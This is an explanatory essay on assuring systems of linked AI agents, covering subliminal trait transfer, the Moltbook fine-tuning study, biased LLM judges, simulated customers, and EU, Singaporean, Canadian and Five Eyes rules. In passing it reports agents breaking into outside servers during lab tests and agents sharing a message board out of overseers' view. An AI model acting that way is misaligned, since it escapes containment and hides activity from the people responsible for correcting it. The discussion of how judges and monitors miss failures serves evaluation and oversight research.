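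Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, so comparing number frequencies with those of an unmodified model could expose part of the signal. The same check would miss most of the signal in OLMo, where the replacement preserved only 5 to 36 per cent of the transfer.

Researchers have begun to develop defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for finding a transferred trait without knowing what to look for. The method assumes that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry that trait, which is hard to reconcile with the results for Ministral. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

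Most of this research concerns easily measured preferences, such as favourite animals and trees. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that more complex traits need further study. Their result for harmful answers is the main reason for concern, but it doesn't show how often such a tendency would pass through the varied data of a normal training run.

### The Moltbook Files

Moltbook provided a large collection of text that agents had written for other purposes, which made it a less artificial test than generated numbers. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) gathered 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the posts at three strengths. The heaviest training used the largest LoRA adapter and went through the data three times instead of once.

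They measured the effect with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with tempting wrong answers based on common misconceptions. The model chose the right answer 36.6 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 18.7 per cent after the heaviest training on Moltbook. Taken alone, this result suggests that training on text written by agents roughly halves a model's truthfulness.

But Brach and colleagues also trained copies of the model on the same number of Reddit posts, with the same settings.

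| Strength of training | Accuracy after Moltbook | Accuracy after Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Heavy | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Training on Reddit text lowered accuracy about as much as training on Moltbook text. With the heaviest training, accuracy fell by 17.9 percentage points with Moltbook and 15.2 with Reddit, so at most 2.7 points of the loss can be attributed to the text being written by agents. That difference amounts to 22 questions and could be due to chance. With light training, the Moltbook model did better than the Reddit one.

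Without the Reddit model, the experiment would only compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so the fall could come from agents having written the training text, from the style of social media or from the fine-tuning itself. The Reddit model underwent the same procedure, so the researchers can separate the first explanation from the other two. The 12 per cent figure, which is how often a student named the owl after training on ordinary numbers, served the same purpose in the owl experiment.

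Brach and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rate how well aligned the models' answers to probing questions were, on a scale up to 100. The original model scored 93.1. The models trained on Moltbook data scored 90.6, 80.0 and 92.5, in order from light to heavy training, and those trained on Reddit data scored 92.5, 75.0 and 86.9. The heaviest Moltbook training left the score almost unchanged, and the 80.0 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the scores don't clearly show the consistent decline after Moltbook training that the researchers describe. They also give no good reason to consider Moltbook more dangerous than Reddit.

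The experiment was also limited to one base model and one test of truthfulness. All six fine-tuned models scored about as well as random guessing, so the test may have been too crude to distinguish the two datasets. The researchers matched the number of posts but not their length. Moltbook posts averaged 3,383 characters, and if the Reddit posts were shorter, a smaller amount of text did similar damage. Some of the Reddit posts may also have been machine-generated. A third dataset, such as encyclopedia articles, would have helped to show whether social media posts are the problem or any raw text would weaken a model trained to follow instructions.

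The researchers tested for truthfulness and harmful answers, not preferences, so they could also have missed a subtle trait. Moltbook's agents had many different owners and instructions, so the posts are less likely to have carried one consistent trait. But if one model had written most of the posts and the student was built on the same base model, the owl experiment would be more relevant than the comparison with Reddit.

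Content filters did help Brach and colleagues mask 48 access keys, 140 password-like strings and seven recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets before they released the data. Filters can catch a leaked password because it is visible in the text, unlike a preference spread across thousands of numbers. The site also linked to itself 13,352 times, more than to any other domain, so a program that gathers training data by following links could collect even more of the site's content. The researchers recommend treating data from agent platforms like other unfiltered social media, with extra checks for passwords and self-links.

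### Training the next assessment agent

Neither DeepSeek's results nor the Moltbook comparison supports a general ban on generated data. An insurer that wants to train next year's assessment agent on this year's closed claims could run a similar comparison. It would fine-tune one copy of the model on claims that agents settled and another on claims that staff settled, then test both copies and the original model on claims whose correct payments are known.

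The two sets would need to contain similar kinds of claims, as well as the same number. If agents settle the easy claims and staff settle the disputed ones, a difference between the models could come from the claims rather than who settled them. The insurer could avoid this by sending a random sample of incoming claims to staff. Those claims would also provide the fresh real data that prevents model collapse.

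If the insurer tested each model on a separate set of claims, it would need about 12,000 claims per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong payments from one in 500 to two in 500. Even then, the test could miss a trait that has little to do with the amount paid, such as a preference for a particular repair firm. The risk is greatest if the new agent starts from the same base model as the agents that settled the claims, which is the most convenient choice for a company that already has a supplier.

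## When models write and mark the tests

To compare agents trained on different data, the insurer needs test claims whose correct payments it already knows. Staff can work out the payments by hand, but a model is faster and cheaper. Developers now use models to write test cases, simulate customers, grade the results and draft the assurance case that cites the grades. Researchers call a model that grades another model's output or behaviour an LLM judge.

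Suppose the insurer's policy covers spoiled food only if the power was off for more than 12 hours, and one model does all four jobs. If that model tends to overlook the 12-hour condition, its test claims will list a payment for an eight-hour power cut as correct. Its simulated customers won't mention how long the power was off. As a judge it will approve the wrong payments, and as a drafter it will cite the high score as evidence. The results are consistent across the four stages only because the model makes the same mistake in each. Using a different model for each stage helps if the models overlook different things, but different models often make the same mistakes.

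### The case for using models

People can't grade tests on the scale that linked agents require. Testing every trio of 20 agents would take 3.42 million runs, and one person grading one run a minute would need about 30 years of full-time work.

Generated tests can also cover situations that seldom appear in records. Momha points out that developers can simulate rare or extreme cases that would be dangerous or costly to observe. The insurer could simulate a flood, a power cut and a fraud attempt on the same night. Invented customers also have no real medical or financial details to leak, although Momha warns that a model may memorise details from its real training data.

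These advantages are greatest when the aim is to find failures. If a generated claim leads to a wrong payment, an employee can check the payment against the policy, regardless of who wrote the claim. A clean record is harder to interpret because the tests may have missed the right cases or the judge may have missed failures.

### Judges favour similar models

A judge without an answer key can rely only on its own knowledge, so a mistake it would also make can look correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether judges therefore give higher scores to models that resemble them.

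Accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91 per cent, their similarity beyond chance is

(0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The researchers refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that models gave to each answer.

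Nine models judged written answers from 39 models as right or wrong. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent.

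Accurate models tend to resemble capable judges, which explains part of the correlation between similarity and scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it less capable.

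Later studies found a related bias in newer models, which favour their own answers. Sometimes a model's own answer may really be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels, cites evidence that simple comparisons do not separate bias from real quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one.

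On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight showed the bias. This gap slightly overstates how far judges promote themselves, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. If all eight behaved alike, each raised its own answer by about 1.07 places. Labelling the answers with the models' names reduced the gap by less than a tenth of a place, so the bias doesn't depend on judges seeing the names. But Ansari and colleagues compared the judges with each other, not with doctors, so their result doesn't show which rankings were right.

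Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a particular test. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97 per cent of the coding criteria, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Because a strong model's failures may be harder to spot, the researchers also compared programs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

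GPT-5 was the extreme case. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8, and four of the 12 judges showed no clear preference for their own programs. An insurer can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy how strongly the judge favours its own programs. A judge that wrongly passed 3 per cent of other models' failing programs and 60 per cent of its own, a rate 20 times as high, could still have excellent overall accuracy.

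A majority vote by five judges from different model families reduced the bias on an instruction-following test but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues also found less bias when judges checked each criterion separately than when they chose the better of two answers.

### When the judge also wrote the training data

A judge from another company can still be closely connected to the model it grades. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the copies against each other.

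Suppose a copy wins 60 per cent of its comparisons when the model that wrote its training data is the judge, and 40 per cent with another judge. The related judge's figure is then 20 per cent above the average of 50 per cent. The researchers averaged this excess over both judges in a pair. It was between 16 and 28 per cent for pairs that included Gemini, but close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama. The bias grew with the share of generated data in the training set.

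The researchers attribute the effect to style, format and wording that the copy picks up from its training data. These features are visible in the text, unlike the signals in subliminal learning, but judges still had difficulty recognising output from the models they had helped to train. An insurer that generates practice claims with one model should therefore not use the same model to grade the agent trained on them. The result for GPT-4o and Llama shows that a connection between the judge and the trained model doesn't always produce a bias, so the insurer would have to measure any bias.

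### Correcting a judge's count

Even an unbiased judge makes mistakes, so the share of runs it flags differs from the true failure rate. Suppose a judge flags 9 per cent of test runs. On a sample that people have labelled, it catches 80 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good runs. If θ is the true failure rate, then

0.09 = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ),

and therefore

θ = (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 5.3 per cent.

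*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Now suppose that the labelled runs came from an older agent, and that the judge shares blind spots with the new agent. If those blind spots cut the judge's catch rate to 40 per cent and it still flags 9 per cent of runs, the failure rate is 0.04/0.35, or about 11.4 per cent. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs, with each figure rounded separately.

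| | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Real failures among the flagged runs | 43 | 46 |
| Good runs wrongly flagged | 47 | 44 |
| Failures the judge missed | 11 | 69 |
| All real failures | 53 | 114 |

An insurer that reviewed only the flagged runs would hardly notice the difference, since about half of them are real failures in both columns. To detect it, the insurer would also have to check runs that the judge passed. A random sample of 200 passed runs would contain about two failures for the first column and about 15 for the second. The people who label the sample should not see the judge's verdicts, or their labels may not be independent.

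A small sample leaves the judge's catch rate uncertain. If a judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. The failure rate would then lie between about 4.6 and 7.5 per cent, even if the insurer knew the false-flag rate exactly.

The insurer could also count failures directly from its human labels, without the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived a formula for which method gives the more precise estimate from the same number of labels, assuming that the labelled runs are a random sample and that the judge has an unlimited supply of runs to mark. If the judge errs equally often on good and bad runs, using it gives a more precise estimate only when its error rate is below about 4 per cent if 5 per cent of runs fail, or below about 0.2 per cent if one run in 500 fails.

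None of the seven judges tested reached the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. For a limit of one wrong payment in 500, the insurer would probably do better to have staff check 1,500 claims and to use the judge to find failures that need fixing.

### One judge with different error rates

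The same judge can be much better at grading one model than another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed each judge had the same error rates for both models widened the gaps to 21.8 and 33 points.

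The correction made things worse because it divides by the judge's catch rate minus its false-flag rate, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimate. That difference is 0.75 in the insurer's example. For Qwen's biology answers it was 0.38 with one judge and 0.53 with the other, but for Gemma's it was only 0.09 and 0.18. A judge's preference for its own model family can't explain the result, since one judge was a Gemma model and still undervalued Gemma 3.

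A different method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model and weakening the conclusion when that quality is low. The insurer therefore needs new human labels when it changes its assessment agent, even if it keeps the same judge.

### Simulated customers

A test can also mislead because its simulated customers are unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent under test, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

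The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give full details at once and seldom complained when something went wrong. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. Four models trained to imitate people or play roles produced lower success rates than people did, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions. In a small trial, a prompt that asked for more human behaviour made some features more realistic but lowered the overall resemblance to people.

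Models also rated the customer's experience more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like and overestimated how willing people would be to use it again, though it slightly underestimated task success. The test's automatic check also disagreed with people, who considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. The check could still be right, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. The insurer needs to know both whether the payment was correct and whether the customer could get through the process.

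*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reasonable average can hide large errors. The study chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, averaging 50. With people in the United States, the same agent averaged 45.2 per cent. But it succeeded with them 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

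Chance may explain part of the first difference, because a task with a 30 per cent success rate has a 17 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. It is less likely to explain the second, though each level of difficulty had only three tasks. Changing only the model that simulated the customer also raised the agent's success rate on the full set of 115 retail tasks, from 67 to 75.9 per cent.

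The agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers were also less reliable for predicting results among speakers of African American Vernacular English. An insurer that tested only with simulated customers could fail to notice that some customers have more trouble getting a claim paid.

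Developers often use simulated customers to choose between agents, and a simulator that raises every agent's score by the same amount would still rank them correctly. Neither study compared enough agents to show whether simulators do this. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

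### Artificial confidence

Momha uses the term "artificial confidence" for high scores on generated data that don't carry over to the real world. Momha argues that training and test data from the same source share the same omissions, so an agent can score well by learning patterns that exist only in the generated data. Without real cases for comparison, nobody can distinguish this from real ability.

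In the 12-hour example, an agent could get every generated claim right and still overpay every real customer whose power was off for eight hours. If such customers made 3 per cent of real claims, the error rate would be 15 times the insurer's limit. More generated claims wouldn't help, because the rule of three bounds the error rate only for cases like those tested.

This reasoning explains how artificial confidence can arise, but not how large it usually is. The difference of up to 14 points between simulated and human customers is one measured case, though it concerns the test, not the agent's training. The argument is weaker when outside information enters the loop. For example, if staff wrote the 12-hour rule into ordinary software that calculated the correct payments, the test would catch the mistake as long as it included some short power cuts.

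### Machine-drafted assurance cases

Models can also write the argument that the test results are meant to support. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tried this for a wildfire monitoring system under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The system is from Catalink, a small company that has to assess its own compliance.

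For each case, an agent took one legal requirement and a short description of the product, searched the company's documents and wrote a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. It drafted 70 cases for seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86.2 per cent) cited a source. The researchers say this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. A reference to a test report counts even if the report is out of date or the test failed. The 49 pieces without a source are useful for showing where the company may lack documentation.

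The researchers then trained a small language model on statements from 40 of the drafted cases to recognise whether one statement supports another. They tested it on records from an independent auditor, covering three requirements that were not in the training data. It judged 21 of 24 pairs of statements correctly (88 per cent), but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 per cent. All the pairs concerned the same product.

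The task was also narrower than reviewing an assurance case. Many of the negative training examples paired evidence with an unrelated claim. A model can learn to reject encryption records as support for a claim about software updates without learning to detect that an encryption test was too weak.

Catalink's product owner, who is also a co-author, examined a sample of the model's decisions and the words that had influenced them most. The product owner gave the 88 per cent version's explanations an average score of 3.06 out of 5 and agreed with only 41.7 per cent of its decisions. To guard against the co-author's bias, the researchers compared these ratings with those of an LLM judge, which agreed with 25 per cent of the decisions and gave the explanations higher scores. The judge and the model that drafted the cases were both Qwen models, so the judge was a less independent check than an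 outside engineer would have been.

Ikhwantri and colleagues did not test whether the product was secure or whether a drafted case would satisfy a regulator, and they say that legal compliance still needs expert assessment. Their method starts from a requirement and searches for material to support it, which could encourage the "paper safety" that followed from assuming the Nimrod was safe. Other tools they mention use a model to suggest reasons why a claim might be false. An engineer can investigate each suggestion, and a bad one wastes time but doesn't make the system look safer than it is.

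## What laws, standards and official guidance ask to be shown

The company behind the wildfire monitoring system started from legal requirements, so it knew which claims its assurance cases had to support. An operator of linked agents has less guidance on which claims to support, because most official rules and guidance place duties on whoever develops a model or deploys an agent, and far fewer cover interactions between agents. The rules and guidance also vary widely in how they treat generated data.

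The main instruments are two laws and three guidance documents. The laws are the European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013, which covers training data. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is for federal departments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint work of cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners).

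| Instrument | Who has to show something | What they assess | Evidence | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | The model | Technical documents; for the most capable models, also evaluations and incident reports | Public summary names models that produced training data |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Developers and operators of listed systems | The system in its intended use, including its links to other systems | Risk management, logs, accuracy tests | Systems that keep learning must limit harmful feedback loops |
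| AI Act, Article 50 | Developers and operators of systems that generate content | The output | Machine-readable marks, notices to people | Labelling |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | Training data | Published description of datasets | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| IMDA (voluntary) | Organisations that deploy agents | Agents separately and together | Risk assessments, tests, logs, audits of human oversight | Mainly as test material |
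| Government of Canada | Federal departments | The agent and how staff use it | Named owner, logs, tests, comparison with human work | No specific rule |
| Australian Signals Directorate (voluntary) | Developers, vendors and operators | The whole system, including interactions | Threat models, shared logs, tests | Recommended for training against attacks |

### Duties on model developers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes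 that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk.

The European Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk. It notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that decision, but describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. For each model with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. The report comes close to a safety case. The Code also lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider.

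But a developer can examine only how its model tends to behave in settings it knows about, and it doesn't know how the insurer has arranged its handoffs, tools and file permissions. A model with an excellent report could still be part of a system that overpays because the assessment agent and the payment agent treat the excess differently.

An insurer that buys a model does not take on the developer's duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a model usually becomes the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning an assessment agent on a year of closed claims would use far less.

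### The delayed rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most direct requirements for linked systems do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. Developers will have to document how such a system interacts with other software, including other AI systems, and make it as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. If the system keeps learning in use, they will also have to reduce the risk that its biased outputs become inputs to its later decisions.

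These duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) links the delay to unfinished technical standards, which are meant to spell out how a developer can comply. The delay is reasonable given the missing standards, but companies are connecting agents in the meantime.

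Household claims would probably fall outside these rules even after 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not payments for spoiled food. The insurer could use the high-risk requirements as a checklist, but in most cases the Act would not require it to show anyone its claims system's error rate.

### Disclosure and labelling of generated data

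The AI Act's summary of training content follows a Commission template with a section on synthetic data. In that section, the developer states whether it created synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else create it. The developer names any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data and describes any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

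Knowing which model produced the data is useful because unintended traits pass most easily between models with the same origin. But the model's name alone would not have revealed the problem in the owl experiment, because the teacher told to love owls and the ordinary teacher were copies of the same model and differed only in their instructions. A developer could complete the template accurately without mentioning those instructions or how it checked the results.

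The template also separates synthetic data from text collected from the web. For web data, larger developers are to list the top 10 per cent of domains by volume. Posts from Moltbook would therefore appear, at most, as one domain name on a long list, with no indication that agents wrote them. The same applies to agents' posts on sites that people also use. The summary therefore covers data that developers generate deliberately much better than the by-products of other organisations' agents.

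California's law, in force since January 2026, requires less detail about synthetic data. Developers must publish a description of their training datasets, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and how they cleaned it. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, but they need not name the models that produced the data or explain its purpose. However, the law applies to more organisations, including any that substantially modify a generative AI system for public use, for example by fine-tuning it. An insurer in California that fine-tuned a claims agent for its customers might therefore have to publish a description even though EU law would not treat it as a model developer.

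Article 50 of the AI Act covers AI output, not training data. Developers must ensure that generated text, images, audio and video carry a mark that software can detect, with exceptions such as standard editing tools. Operators must disclose deepfakes. They must also label generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes that the Article 50 requirements began to apply on 2 August. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

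A mark shows that a machine produced something, but not which records the machine used, whether anyone checked the result or who changed it afterwards. At the AI Village, a label would have identified the empty contact file as AI-generated, but the agents already knew that one of them had created it and needed to know that it contained no contacts. Article 50 also requires developers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require an insurer's agent to identify itself to a repair firm's agent, because the duty protects humans.

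### The Commission's first investigations

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how developers must provide access, how the Commission selects independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

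The Commission started with a broad request for evidence. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in late August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

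In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins during their tests. EU officials had said in the summer that both companies told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin, citing Euronews, the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

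*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### Does the Act cover a failed test?

The dispute is about whether the AI Act applies to testing inside a company. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies' incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

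Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. Article 2(8) partly supports this view, because its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that breaks into another company's servers during a simulated exercise does not fit that definition well.

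The answer may therefore depend on which model was running. The developer has a stronger argument for using the exclusion for work before release if the model was still unreleased. If the model had already been released, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk already applied. A separate exclusion covers models built solely for scientific research, but a company that develops a model to sell would have difficulty relying on it.

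The outcome matters for assurance because several of the most serious known agent failures happened during tests. If the exclusion covers such tests, the Commission could still demand evidence that a released model is safe to use, but might have no right to evidence that the developer can contain the model during testing.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors have recently gained access to some of this evidence through voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

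OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements are a clear improvement on tests that a developer runs and reports alone. An assessor who can read internal records might notice something like the message board that OpenAI's agents used for weeks. But a reader of a published report can't tell how much a redaction matters, and a delay could mean customers learn about a problem after deploying the model. The reports would be easier to rely on if assessors stated how many passages the company removed and whether the removals affected a conclusion.

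Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The access is similarly close, but a bank examiner's authority comes from law and doesn't depend on the bank's consent. The Commission's power to appoint independent experts is closer to a bank regulator's. Neither METR's staff nor the Commission's experts would normally see an insurer's claims system, so their reports can support the part of an assurance case about the underlying model but not the part about how the insurer has connected its agents.

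### Singapore's framework before and after May

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework's first edition on 22 January. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The second edition, version 1.5, came out in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It keeps the four parts and adds a section on systemic and multi-agent risks.

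The new section describes agents that multiply without central management, misunderstand each other, have conflicting goals, or collude. In one example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks large refunds. Both agents follow their instructions, so testing each separately would find no fault. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far such risks differ in kind from those of single agents.

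The framework therefore recommends testing agents individually and together, and testing what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one. The May edition also treats system complexity and the use of outside suppliers as reasons to rate a deployment as riskier. It recommends a formal review when somebody changes one agent, because the change can affect others in the same workflow.

It also suggests that companies check their human oversight by monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. At the insurer, this could reveal an employee who approves every payment within two seconds. A low rate of overruling proves little by itself, because it could mean that the agent is accurate or that the reviewer has stopped checking. The insurer could tell the two apart by adding claims with known errors to the queue.

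IMDA gives less guidance on agents that belong to different organisations. It warns that outcomes become harder to test and anticipate when one organisation can't inspect another's system. It recommends contracts that divide responsibilities, disclosures about what an agent does with data, and records of its tool use. If a supplier can't provide these, IMDA says the organisation should consider alternatives or a narrower use.

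By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines the agents in its suppliers' software to each supplier's own platform, partly because nobody has exhaustively tested what they do across platforms. This is a sensible precaution, but it avoids interaction across platforms rather than showing that it is safe. A company whose business depends on dealing with other companies' agents can't confine them this way everywhere.

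Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

### A named owner in Canada

Under Canada's guide, each agent needs a named human owner, who remains accountable even when the agent acts autonomously within its permissions. The owner is also responsible for any other agents that the agent uses. When owners leave their jobs, the department has to pause, reassign or deactivate their agents unless someone else explicitly takes over.

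The guide also calls for a log that the agent cannot alter, a way to stop the agent from outside, and tests with hostile and worst-case inputs. It recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results. If the insurer did this with a random sample of claims, it could estimate the agent's error rate without relying on another model's judgement. The guide doesn't specify how many cases to compare, so a department could follow it and still compare too few to detect a rare error.

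A named owner makes it harder for a department to blame the software. But the owner can control only the department's side of an exchange with an outside agent. The guide's advice to treat outside text as data to analyse, and never as instructions, limits the effect such an agent can have, but it gives the department no way to check whether the agent's text is true.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The five countries' agencies go furthest in treating the connected system as the thing to assess. Their guidance, which CISA (2026) dates to 1 May, calls analysing components separately "insufficient" because security risks often come from interactions. Spera likewise proves that safe components can form an unsafe system.

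For the analysis, the agencies recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped to develop. An analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as a wrong payment, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each action and what information comes back. For each action, the analyst asks how a loss could result if the action happened, failed to happen, came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, went on too long, or stopped too soon. At the insurer, sending a payment twice would be unsafe, and a delayed confirmation could cause this. The method can therefore find dangers that arise even when every agent works as designed, although it still depends on what the analyst thinks of.

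The guidance also recommends keeping a single audit log of all exchanges between agents, and running tests both with and without other agents present. Yang and colleagues found that most security evaluations of multi-agent systems lack this comparison.

The agencies also suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that agents check each other's outputs. Agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right if their errors share a cause, so an operator that follows this advice needs to measure how often its agents err on the same cases.

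The agencies recommend using synthetic data to train agents to withstand attacks. They do not explain how to check whether such data resembles real attacks or carries unwanted traits from the model that produced it.

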